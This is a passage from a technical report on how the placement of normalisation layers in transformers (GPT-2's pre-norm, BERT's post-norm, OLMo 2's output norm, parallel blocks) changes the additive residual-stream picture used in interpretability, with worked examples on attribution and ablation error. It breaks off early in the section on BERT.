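# How pre-norm, post-norm and parallel transformer layouts change the residual-stream picture

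## The residual stream, and where each layout puts its norms

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that turn a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into predictions. At each token position, the network holds a vector of numbers that its layers revise one after another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what a network computes from its weights and activations, call this vector the residual stream. In the designs they study most, a layer changes the stream only by adding to it. The final vector is therefore a sum, so researchers can ask how much each part of the network contributed to a prediction.

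The placement of a transformer's normalisation steps ("norms"), which rescale a vector to a standard size, determines whether the residual stream remains a plain sum. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, normalises a copy of the stream each time a layer reads it and leaves the stream itself unchanged. BERT, Google's 2018 text encoder, normalises the stream after every addition, so each norm rescales everything that earlier layers have added. An interpretability tool designed around GPT-2 therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to BERT.

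### Inside a transformer block

A GPT-type model looks up each token in an embedding matrix W_E, which gives a starting vector x with d entries. The vector then passes through a series of blocks, each containing an attention module and an MLP module (multilayer perceptron, a two-layer network). A residual connection adds each module's output to that module's input, and a module together with its residual connection is called a sublayer. After the last block, an unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which softmax turns into probabilities for the next token.

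Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. An attention module consists of several heads, and each head does two separable computations. To get its attention pattern, it multiplies the vector at the current position i by a matrix W_Q, which gives a query, and the vector at each available position j by a matrix W_K, which gives a key. The dot product of query and key is a score, and a softmax over the scores gives weights A_ij that add up to one. To get its output, the head multiplies each x_j by a value matrix W_V, averages the results with the weights A_ij, and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O. Nothing nonlinear stands between W_V and W_O, so one matrix W_OV = W_O W_V can replace the pair:

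head output at position i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

In the same way W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K gives the score directly as x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, up to a constant factor.

Textbooks usually describe the attention heads as stacking their results and passing the stack through one big output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that the answer is the same if each head multiplies its result by its own slice of that matrix and adds the output to the stream separately. The heads of a module can therefore be studied one at a time.

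The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU or GeLU to every entry, and multiplies by an output matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the result as a sum over neurons, where each neuron contributes its activation times its own fixed output vector.

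In this report, a sublayer's *read* is the linear map it applies to the stream (W_Q, W_K and W_V for a head, the input matrix for an MLP), and its *write* is the vector it adds back.

### Norms are linear except for one division

LayerNorm, the older of the two common norms, computes

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + β

Here μ(x) is the mean of the d entries of x, σ(x) is their standard deviation, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Training sets the gain γ and the bias β, which each have one entry per dimension. Implementations add a tiny constant under the square root in σ to avoid dividing by zero.

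RMSNorm drops the mean and the bias:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced RMSNorm on the hypothesis that LayerNorm's success comes from rescaling, not centring. Apart from the bias, the two norms give the same output when the mean of x is zero. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all use RMSNorm.

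These formulas look nonlinear throughout, but most of each one is plain matrix algebra. Subtracting the mean from every entry is the same as multiplying x by the matrix C = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is the vector of all ones. C does not depend on the input. It deletes the part of x that points along 1 and keeps the rest. The gain is also a fixed matrix, the diagonal matrix Γ with γ on its diagonal. So

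LayerNorm(x) = (1/σ(x)) ΓC x + β

RMSNorm(x) = (1/RMS(x)) Γ x

The only nonlinear step left is the division by σ(x) or RMS(x). This normalisation scale is a single number for each token position and each norm.

In a small example with d = 4 and a gain of one, the stream is the sum of two writes, a = (2, 2, −2, −2) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1). The sum is (3, 1, −1, −3), and its RMS is √5, about 2.24. RMSNorm therefore returns a/2.24 + b/2.24, which shrinks the entries of a from ±2 to ±0.89. Normalising a and b separately and then adding them would incorrectly give (2, 0, 0, −2). If b is doubled, the sum becomes (4, 0, 0, −4) and its RMS rises to 2.83, so the entries that a contributes fall to ±0.71 even though a is unchanged. Each write keeps its direction and its own term in the sum, but the size of every term depends on all the writes together.

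Ferrando and colleagues credit Kobayashi and colleagues with the remark that LayerNorm is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) if σ(x) is treated as a constant. A scale held at its value from the actual run is called a frozen scale. It follows that, with a frozen scale, the affine map and the norm agree exactly on that run. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, make the weaker claim that an affine map approximates the norm well for a fixed input. The map becomes an approximation when somebody deletes or changes a write but keeps using the old scale, as in the example with the doubled b.

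One can also fold the linear parts of the norm into neighbouring weights. If a sublayer applies a matrix W directly to LayerNorm's output, then W·LayerNorm(x) = (1/σ(x)) (WΓC) x + Wβ, so WΓC can replace W. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) makes the same point for RMSNorm, where the query, key and value matrices absorb the gain. This folding requires that the norm's output be used only as input to such matrices, as it is in GPT-2. In BERT, the normalised vector also continues along the residual connection, so folding the gain into the next matrix does not remove it from the stream.

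### The picture without norms

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic wanted the simplest setting for reverse-engineering a transformer, so they trained models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and left norms and biases out of their equations. The trained models do contain norms, one at every read from the residual stream, but they argue in an appendix that everything in a norm except its scaling can be folded into the adjacent weights. Most later interpretability work on language models starts from the resulting picture, and Barez and colleagues still present it in much the same form.

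Its first statement is that the stream after n sublayers equals the embedding plus all the writes so far:

x_n = x_0 + w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n

Nothing acts on the stream between writes, so a vector that an early sublayer adds stays at full size to the end unless a later sublayer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components do this. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, and some heads attend mostly to the current token and write back something close to the negative of what they read. They suggest that such components may free up room, since the stream has few dimensions for the amount of information it carries. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one.

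Because layers only add to the stream, any early component connects to any later one through a single matrix product, however many layers lie between. If an early layer writes through an output matrix W_O¹ and a later layer reads through an input matrix W_I², the early layer contributes W_I² W_O¹ times its activations to the later layer's input. Elhage and colleagues call this product the virtual weights between the two layers, and one can compute it without running the model. The size of the product indicates how strongly the later layer responds to what the earlier one writes.

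Path expansion carries the same idea through to the output. Write t_i for the token at position i as a vector with a single one in it. A transformer with no layers at all gives the logits W_U W_E t_i. It sees only the present token, so the best it can learn is which token tends to follow which. Adding one attention layer with heads h gives

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j

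The first term is the direct path, which skips every layer. Each remaining term is a path through one head. The matrix W_U W_OV^h W_E has a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary, and each entry gives how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives about 2.5 billion entries per head. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, the eigenvalues of these matrices suggested that 10 of the 12 heads mostly copy, meaning that attending to a token raises the logit of that same token.

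For two layers, start with the stripped-down version in Ferrando and colleagues, which has one head per layer and ignores attention patterns. The first layer maps x to (I + W¹)x, the second maps the result to (I + W²)(I + W¹)x, where W¹ and W² are the heads' W_OV matrices, and multiplying out gives

W_U x + W_U W¹ x + W_U W² x + W_U W² W¹ x

The terms are the direct path, a route through each head alone, and a route through both heads in turn. With many heads per layer and the patterns put back, the last kind of term becomes

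Σ_j (A^{h2} A^{h1})_ij W_U W_OV^{h2} W_OV^{h1} W_E t_j

for every pair of a first-layer head h1 and a second-layer head h2. The pair behaves like one extra head, with pattern A^{h2}A^{h1} and output-value matrix W_OV^{h2}W_OV^{h1}. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Two layers of 12 heads give 1 direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 virtual heads, 169 terms in all.

Even in this norm-free model, the logits are linear in the tokens only if one first runs the model, records the attention patterns A and holds them fixed, because A comes from a softmax over quantities that depend on the stream. Elhage and colleagues call this freezing the attention patterns. A normalisation scale can be frozen in the same way, except that it is one number instead of a matrix. MLPs are harder to handle. One can expand the input to an MLP neuron into paths, just as one expands the logits,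 and one can multiply the MLP's output matrix by W_U to see each neuron's direct effect on the logits. But the GeLU in between is nonlinear, so a path that enters an MLP has to end there, and a new path has to start from the MLP's output.

Elhage and colleagues also used the expansion to measure how much the virtual heads matter in their two-layer model. They first ran the model and saved all the attention patterns. They then ran it again with those patterns forced, storing each head's output and adding zeros to the stream in its place, which left only the direct path. A third run forced the same patterns but added the stored outputs to the stream. Those outputs had been computed without input from other heads, so the logits contained exactly the direct path and the single-head terms. The differences in loss between successive runs give the value of each order of term. Virtual heads contributed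 little in this model, though Elhage and colleagues expected them to matter more in larger ones. The procedure is sound only because the stream is a sum, so terms of a given order can be removed without changing the others.

### How one head feeds another

A second-layer head reads the stream through three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and a first-layer head's output can reach it through any of them. In V-composition, the output enters through W_V, and the later head passes on information that the earlier head had already moved. This produces the virtual heads. In Q-composition and K-composition, the output enters through W_Q or W_K and changes where the later head attends.

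They appear when we expand the attention score instead of the logits. The score of a second-layer head is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where x_i and x_j are streams that first-layer heads have already written to. If we substitute the sum of the embedding and the first-layer heads' outputs for each stream, the score expands into paths, as the logits do. One term involves only the two embeddings, and the others involve a first-layer head on the query side, the key side, or both.

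The standard example is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose the text has mentioned "Green Park" and has now reached "Green" again.

1. In the first layer, a head that always attends one token back has copied information about "Green" into the stream at the position of "Park".
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the present token, "Green". The key at the position of "Park" contains the copied "Green", the two match, and the head attends there.
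3. The head's W_OV matrix copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Park".

Step 2 is K-composition, in which the first-layer write enters through W_K. This write contributes the term t_iᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^{h1} W_E t_{j−1} to the attention score. The term compares the present token with the token before position j. Without the write, the key at each position would describe only the token at that position, and the head could find the earlier "Green" but not the word after it. Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

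To find such pairs from weights alone, they measured K-composition as the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the product W_QK W_OV^{h1}, divided by the Frobenius norms of the two factors, minus the value that random matrices would give. Their original plot showed K-composition with a single first-layer head and nothing else of note, but they later found a bug in the code that computed it. In the corrected plot, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. Comparing a write with a read in this way assumes that nothing happens to the vector in between, so the position of the norms matters for these scores.

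### Two ways of reading logits off the stream

Direct logit attribution splits an output logit into contributions from each component. If a component c writes the vector w_c at the last position, its contribution to a token's logit is the dot product of w_c with that token's unembedding vector. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the softmax output, so researchers often look at the difference between two tokens' logits. The method measures only a component's direct effect on the output, so the previous-token head in the induction example could score close to zero on "Park" and still be necessary for predicting it.

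The logit lens applies the model's output head to an intermediate state, skipping the remaining layers, to see which tokens score highest. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist introduced it. Without norms, the lens logits after layer 10 are the sum of the direct attributions of the embedding and of everything written up to layer 10. If the model has a norm before the unembedding, both the lens and direct attribution need a rule for handling that norm's scale.

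### Four layouts and one ambiguous name

The equations below take a block with input x and output x′, and y stands for the stream between attention and MLP.

| Layout | Attention step | MLP step | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | y = x + Attn(Norm(x)) | x′ = y + MLP(Norm(y)) | GPT-2, Llama 3.1 |
| Post-norm | y = Norm(x + Attn(x)) | x′ = Norm(y + MLP(y)) | original transformer, BERT |
| Output norm | y = x + Norm(Attn(x)) | x′ = y + Norm(MLP(y)) | OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
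| Parallel block | x′ = x + Attn(Norm(x)) + MLP(Norm(x)) | same step | GPT-J, PaLM |

In the pre-norm row, x is outside the norm, so the stream is a sum of writes at every depth, and the scales affect only each sublayer's input. Pre-norm models also apply a last norm to the stream before the unembedding. In the post-norm row, x is inside the norm, so the norm divides the stream after every addition, and a model with 12 blocks divides its embedding 24 times. In the output-norm row, x is again outside the norm, which sets the size of each write before it is added.

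The parallel block places its norms as a pre-norm block does, but its MLP reads the same x as the attention module instead of the y that attention has just updated, so no path runs from a block's attention into the same block's MLP. The two modules share one norm in some parallel models and have separate norms in others.

Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Google's open models, combine two of these placements by computing x + Norm(F(Norm(x))), where F is either module. Kan, Li and colleagues call this Peri-LN in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), and they include OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in the same category. But the OLMo 2 report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), gives the formula h := x + RMSNorm(Attention(x)), which has no norm on the module's input. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), an interpretability paper, also describes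 OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 as normalising the outputs of attention and MLP before the addition, whereas it describes Llama 3.1 as pre-norm.

The label "post-norm" is ambiguous. People use it for both BERT's layout, Norm(x + F(x)), and OLMo 2's, x + Norm(F(x)), because in both the norm comes after the module. But the two have nearly opposite effects on the residual stream. BERT normalizes the running total, while OLMo 2 normalizes only each module's output before adding it, so its final stream is still a plain sum. From here on, "post-norm" means only BERT's layout, and "output norm" means OLMo 2's. With an unfamiliar model, it is safest to find the line of code that does the addition and check whether the sum itself is then normalized.

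### Why most decoders moved to pre-norm

The original 2017 transformer, a translation model, was post-norm, and so was BERT. These models were awkward to train and needed a warm-up, a phase at the start in which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its full value. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of warm-up on a small German-to-English translation task. A post-norm transformer trained with the Adam optimiser reached a BLEU score (a standard measure of translation quality) of about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without. The length of the warm-up also mattered. With 500 steps instead of the usual 4,000, and the higher of two learning rates, the score was 2.77.

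Xiong and colleagues explain why post-norm transformers need warm-up by looking at gradients at initialisation. In a post-norm transformer, the expected gradients for parameters near the output are large, so starting with the full learning rate destabilises training. In a pre-norm transformer, the gradients are well-behaved. Xiong and colleagues could train pre-norm models without warm-up and get comparable results in less time, on both translation and BERT pre-training. A follow-up, *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020), complicated this explanation by examining vanishing gradients. At initialisation, these occur in the post-norm decoder but not in the post-norm encoder or in pre-norm models.

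By then pre-norm was already in use. GPT-2 had moved one norm in front of attention and the other in front of the MLP, as *Enhancing Cloud-Based Large Language Model Processing with Elasticsearch and Transformer Models* (2024) recounts. (Xiong and colleagues mistakenly cite the GPT-2 report among post-norm work in their introduction.) Kan and colleagues describe pre-norm as the standard since then, and interpretability research on GPT-style models developed on pre-norm models.

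In pre-norm, nothing limits the size of the writes, so the stream can become very large in deep models. For pre-norm with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), Kan and colleagues could only prove an upper bound on the final stream's size that grows exponentially with depth. The bound grows linearly if each write is also normalized.

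## GPT-2: how exact the additive picture is with pre-norm

GPT-2 comes in four sizes, from Small, with 12 blocks and 124 million parameters, to XL, with 48 blocks and 1.5 billion. GPT-2 Small has 25 LayerNorms, including the one before the unembedding, and none of them changes the stream. The final state at each position is therefore exactly the starting vector (a token embedding plus a learned position vector) plus 24 writes, two from each block, apart from floating-point rounding.

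### One scale for everything a sublayer reads

Suppose a sublayer reads the stream x_n = x_0 + w_1 + … + w_n through a matrix W. With the gain and the centring folded into W, it receives

W·LayerNorm(x_n) = (1/σ_n) (W̃x_0 + W̃w_1 + … + W̃w_n) + Wβ, where W̃ = WΓC

Every earlier write is multiplied by the same matrix W̃ and divided by the same number σ_n. The ratio between two writes' contributions to a neuron's input therefore doesn't depend on σ_n, which only affects how large the whole sum is relative to the constant Wβ.

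In an attention head, the scales of other positions come in as well. The value side of the head becomes

head output at i = Σ_j (A_ij / σ_j) W_OV ΓC x_j + W_OV β

so the weight on a write at position j is A_ij/σ_j, not A_ij. The attention score between positions i and j acquires a factor 1/(σ_i σ_j), apart from the terms that come from β.

Path expansion still works, but each path picks up one division for every norm it passes. In a two-layer attention-only model, the direct path gets only the factor 1/σ_f, where σ_f is the scale of the final norm at position i. A path that carries the token at position k to position j through head h1, and from there to i through head h2, becomes

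(1/σ_f) · (A^{h2}_ij / σ_2,j) · (A^{h1}_jk / σ_1,k) · W_U W_OV^{h2} W_OV^{h1} W_E t_k

with gains and centring absorbed into the matrices. The terms still add up to the logits, along with constants from the biases.

Elhage and colleagues describe this in their framework's appendix on layer normalisation. Because a scalar can move freely along a linear path, they treat each normalisation scale as a variable reweighting of all the paths through that norm. They acknowledge that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare, such as virtual attention heads composed of heads from different layers. Two paths that go through the same norms at the same positions are scaled by the same factors, so one can compare them from weights and attention patterns alone. Comparing any other pair requires the actual σ values, which change with every input.

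Their appendix contrasts this with batch normalisation, which uses fixed statistics after training and so can be folded completely into the adjacent weights. They suggest training language models with batch normalisation to avoid the problem, but it performs worse in these models because the statistics shift between training and use.

They also mention a shortcut for the first attention layer. Its norm acts on the embedding alone, so one can normalise every row of the embedding matrix in advance and drop that norm. This works in their models because they add position information inside attention, just before W_Q and W_K. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the stream, so the shortcut would need a separate entry for every pair of token and position.

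### Folding in practice

TransformerLens, a software library that many interpretability researchers use, folds LayerNorm's fixed parts into the neighbouring weights by default. It folds the gain into the matrices that read the stream. It could fold the centring there too, but instead it subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the stream, so every write has mean zero, and so does the stream. This doesn't change the model's output, because LayerNorm would have removed the mean at every read anyway. After this step, σ equals the RMS of the stream, so the stream vector has length σ√d, or about 27.7σ for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions.

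Weight comparisons should use the folded weights. The K-composition score, for example, should use CΓ W_QK ΓC, because a large gain on one dimension makes a head more sensitive to whatever earlier heads write there. The score doesn't include σ. It measures how well a write lines up with a read, and it can be high for a pair of heads whose term is tiny in an actual run.

### Exact for one run, wrong for an ablation

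Suppose the stream before the final norm is the sum of two writes, a = (3, 3, −3, −3) and b = (4, −4, 4, −4), and the norm has a gain of one and no bias. The sum is (7, −1, 1, −7), which has mean zero and σ = 5. Token P has the unembedding vector (1, 0, 0, −1) and token Q has (½, ½, −½, −½).

| | Token P | Token Q |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of a, with σ = 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Contribution of b, with σ = 5 | 1.6 | 0 |
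| Logit in the actual run | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Frozen-scale prediction without b | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Actual logit without b, with σ = 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The first three rows describe the run exactly. But if we delete b, the standard deviation falls from 5 to 3, and every remaining contribution grows by a factor of 5/3. The logit of P drops by 0.8, only half of b's contribution. The logit of Q rises by 0.8, although b contributed nothing to it.

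For any component c, with σ the old scale and σ′ the new one,

effect of deleting c = contribution of c + (1 − σ/σ′) × contribution of everything else

leaving out the constant from β. The second term can be large even when the scale barely moves, because "everything else" is so much bigger than one component. Suppose a head adds 0.1 to a logit of 10, and deleting it shrinks the scale by half a percent. The second term is then about −0.05, which cancels half of the head's contribution.

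At the final norm, the true logits are the frozen-scale prediction times σ/σ′, so the tokens stay in the right order and only the spread between their logits is wrong (again ignoring β). An error at an earlier norm is harder to correct because it then passes through softmaxes and GeLUs.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of the error in GPT-2 Small. For every attention head, it compared the frozen-scale attribution to the correct token's logit with the true direct effect, computed by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the norm. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% interval: 30% to 66%). These measurements are for single logits, and the error on the difference between two tokens' logits could be quite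 different.

The error also usually goes in one direction. *Self-repair* occurs when deleting a component changes the output less than its direct effect predicts, because another part of the model compensates. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identifies the final LayerNorm as one cause. On the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effect, ablating a head reduced the LayerNorm scale in 100% of cases when the ablation replaced the head's output with zeros, 98.75% when it used the head's mean output, and 90.66% when it used the head's output from another input. A smaller scale amplifies the remaining writes, and if these also raise the same token's logit, they restore part of what was lost.

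Researchers sometimes freeze the scale during an ablation to shut off this channel. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this while looking for backup heads, which take over when the main heads for a task are removed. It first checks the method by recording the mean and scale of every norm in GPT-2 Small and replaying them on an otherwise unchanged run. The logits came out within 0.001 of the originals, which confirms that a frozen scale is exact for its own run. Freezing the scales while deleting the main heads then raised the AUC for separating backup heads from the rest from 0.941 to 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So in this case the backup behaviour was real, and the changing scales had only added noise.

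The ablation error matters less for methods that never delete anything. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a six-layer pre-norm transformer on legal moves in the board game Othello and split every sublayer's output into learned features. They then traced each feature's activation back to earlier features by treating LayerNorm as linear and attention patterns as constant. For attention, the only other approximation is the imperfect split into features. For MLPs, they also had to hold part of the activation function constant. This shows where an activation came from on a given board, but not what would happen if one of the earlier features were missing.

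### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If the scale hardly varied, one could replace it with a constant, and frozen-scale accounting would then always be right. Baroni and colleagues tried this on all four GPT-2 sizes, replacing σ in each norm with its average over a batch of text, which turns the norm into a fixed affine map. Replacing σ in every norm at once damaged the models irreparably, so the team did it one norm at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data.

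They first removed the norms in front of the MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, they removed one at step 20 and another every two steps after that. Next they removed the norms that feed queries and keys, then those that feed values, and lastly the final norm. An extra loss term penalised differences in σ between positions, which pushed the model towards residual streams where a constant could replace σ. An early version without this term worked on GPT-2 Small but did not scale to larger models.

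The table gives cross-entropy loss (lower is better) on held-out OpenWebText and on a filtered version of the Pile, another text collection. The control models had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept their norms.

| GPT-2 size | OpenWebText: original | Control | No norms | Filtered Pile: original | Control | No norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
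| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The models without norms beat the original GPT-2s on OpenWebText because they had extra training on this kind of text. The fair comparison is with the controls, and their loss is 0.014 to 0.067 higher than that of the controls. A rise of 0.025, as in GPT-2 XL, means the model gives the correct token about 2.5% less probability on (geometric) average. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to contribute a little at run time.

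The one large failure was on the unfiltered Pile, where GPT-2 XL without norms had a mean loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, so the high mean came from a very small number of sequences on which the model was wildly overconfident. The filtered Pile leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as some control characters. It looks as if a constant scale fails badly on inputs unlike those used to set it, where a real norm would have kept the values in range.

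In GPT-2 Small without norms, the error of direct logit attribution fell from 49% to 0%. That had to happen, since a constant σ makes the last step linear and the two quantities become algebraically identical. (The control's error was 58%, so fine-tuning by itself didn't help.)

The result for attribution patching is more informative. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change from gradients, which takes much less compute but assumes that the model responds linearly. Many people blamed LayerNorm for its errors. Baroni and colleagues compared the estimates with the true effects on 480 prompts in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. They patched the stream before each block, where the method is known to be inaccurate. Removing the norms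 did not improve the estimates (−0.026 on average across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082), so the error must come mostly from the other nonlinearities, in attention and the MLPs.

The fine-tuned models also differ from GPT-2 in ways that limit their use as stand-ins for it. In GPT-2 Medium, the residual-stream vector at the first token is normally close to ten times as long as at other positions, but it is no longer unusually long after the normalization layers are removed. The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token also fell, from 55% to 45%.

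The models without norms also became overconfident. GPT-2's last MLP contains a few "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but push all logits up or down about equally. Direct logit attribution between two tokens therefore gives such a neuron a score near zero. The neuron affects the predictions through σ, because a larger write makes the stream longer, the final norm then divides by more, and the logits move closer together. In the example above, b did this to token Q. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the three strongest such neurons with their averages, the loss rose in the original GPT-2 Medium but did not change in the version without norms. Removing the norms had lowered the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, from 2.86 to 2.53.

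### Streams that grow with depth

The scale varies with depth as well as between positions. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023), StefanHex and TurnTrout, two LessWrong writers, ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL and plotted the length of the stream vector at each layer. They report that it grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those 36 layers the scale becomes almost five times as large, and reads at layer 41 divide a write from layer 5 by this larger scale.

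If σ follows the average trend, the two divisions by σ on a path through heads in layers 40 and 41 are together about 22 times as strong as those on a path through heads in layers 5 and 6. Later layers also have larger weights. StefanHex and TurnTrout found that the size of GPT-2 XL's W_OV matrices increases with depth at roughly the same rate as the attention outputs. Comparing virtual heads by their weights alone would therefore overrate the late ones.

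Their preferred explanation is that training produces this growth because normalisation makes old vectors hard to cancel. A sublayer receives only the normalised stream, so it has no direct information about an old vector's true length and cannot easily write its exact negative. Making new writes 4.5% larger is easier, and over many layers the old ones become small by comparison.

The evidence for this is mixed. The growth seems to be built into the weights, since the outputs of the MLPs in layers 30 to 43 grow at the observed rate even when the inputs are random vectors of a fixed size. However, random vectors activate about four times as many neurons as real streams, so they are a poor substitute. In some models from EleutherAI, the stream's norm shrinks in places, which neither writer expected. The writers suggest that a model may learn to predict the scale well enough to delete things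 from the stream after all.

Measurements on a newer pre-norm model point the same way. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's write with the stream it joins in Llama 3.1 70B, on ten grade-school maths problems. In much of the first half of the network the writes point partly against the stream, which they interpret as erasing features. Around the middle this reverses, and later writes reinforce what is already there. So deletion appears to be common, even though the norms hide the scale. (A write that both erases an old feature and adds a new one is hard to detect this way, as they acknowledge.)

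The stream grew quickly in Llama too, but the size of the writes relative to the stream dropped sharply around the middle layers and recovered only in the last few. The effect already exists at initialisation. Because every sublayer gets a normalised input, all writes start out with about the same expected length, and a write of fixed length turns a long vector less than a short one. Larger weights in later layers can compensate for this, but weight decay penalises them.

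### Probing the raw and the normalised stream

Sublayers receive the normalised stream, so researchers may do better to study it than the raw sum. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used structural probes to compare the two in GPT-2-base, the smallest GPT-2. A structural probe is a linear map, here to 64 dimensions, trained so that squared distances between the mapped word vectors match the number of steps between the words in a sentence's grammatical tree. The score, UUAS (undirected unlabelled attachment score), is the share of the tree's edges that can be reconstructed from these distances.

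The comparison isolates the effect of dividing by σ. The bias β cancels because the probe uses only differences between vectors, and the probe's matrix can absorb the gain and the centring. No fixed matrix can reproduce the division, because σ differs from word to word.

Probing the normalised stream instead of the raw one made almost no difference. The best score on the raw stream was 0.7755, just after the attention module of the eighth block, and the best on the normalised stream was 0.7741, one sublayer earlier. Scores on the normalised stream were 0.005 lower on average across all depths, and the two differed by more than 0.015 only at the deepest points, where the raw stream grows sharply. Vigneaux and colleagues trained one probe at each depth and did not test how much scores vary between training runs, so the 0.0014 gap between the peaks means little.

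A probe compares words within one sentence. If the words' scales are similar, dividing by them shrinks all distances by about the same factor, and the reconstructed tree stays the same. Either version therefore works for this kind of question through most of the network. This reasoning doesn't apply to ablations, where the problem is that the scale changes between two runs.

### Hewitt's objection to calling the stream linear

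In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt argues that researchers should stop describing the residual stream as linear. A late state is linear in the earlier writes, since it is their sum, each with weight one. But if we add a vector v to the stream at some layer, as people do when they steer a model, the later state does not change by v, or by any simple function of v, because every sublayer after that point receives a different input and writes something different. Hewitt attributes this mostly to the MLPs' activation functions and the norms.

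He adds that if such a sum made a transformer deeply linear, every neural network would be deeply linear. Even without residual connections, a network's last state is a weighted sum of all layer outputs, with weight one on the last layer and zero on the others.

He also doesn't accept that sublayers read and write linearly. Starting with a matrix multiplication doesn't make a function linear, and an MLP whose matrix has full rank can respond to any direction in the stream. He argues that a norm makes the writes nonlinear too.

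The last point does not apply to GPT-2. Hewitt writes the MLP as Norm(W₂ f(W₁x)), where f is the activation function, but GPT-2 has no norm after W₂, so the MLP's output remains a plain sum over neurons. His point about rank is right for MLPs but not for attention heads. A head in GPT-2 Small reads the 768-dimensional stream through matrices of rank 64 at most, so each matrix maps at least 704 dimensions to zero.

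In a plain network, one without residual connections, the sum has only one term with a non-zero weight and explains nothing. In GPT-2 Small, it has 25 such terms, and each reaches every later read through a fixed matrix and a shared scale. The first layer of a plain network can influence the third only through the second layer's nonlinearity, so the product of the first layer's output weights and the third layer's input weights describes no actual route. Residual connections provide that route, which is why virtual weights exist. Elhage and colleagues claim linearity only with attention patterns held fixed and normalisation scales set aside, so their claim applies to a single run.

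This reply does not refute Hewitt's main point. We cannot predict from an exact account of one run how the model will respond when somebody changes the stream. Attribution patching did not improve in GPT-2 without norms, which suggests that no treatment of LayerNorm will solve this problem. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors to the stream often works, perhaps because residual connections make such functions easy to learn, but he wants each method judged by its results rather than by appeal to the architecture.

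The logit lens, for example, is still a sum of direct contributions in GPT-2, but it uses the chosen layer's scale instead of the final one. This sum is well defined, but the additive structure doesn't guarantee that it resembles the model's final prediction. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the lens starts to approach the final output only around the middle of the network.

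## BERT: splitting a post-norm state into a sum

BERT-base has 12 blocks and 768 dimensions, like GPT-2 Small. But it normalises the stream itself after each of its 24 additions, so its final state is not a plain sum of writes. If we know every normalisation scale from the run, we can still split the final state into one term per write. Each term is multiplied by a factor from every norm applied after that write, so early writes pick up many more factors than late ones.

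### One norm distributes over a sum

Take a vector y that is a sum of parts y_1 + y_2 + …. Centring and the gain are linear and act on each part separately. Only σ depends on all the parts together. So

LayerNorm(y) = Σ_j γ ⊙ (y_j − μ(y_j)) / σ(y) + β

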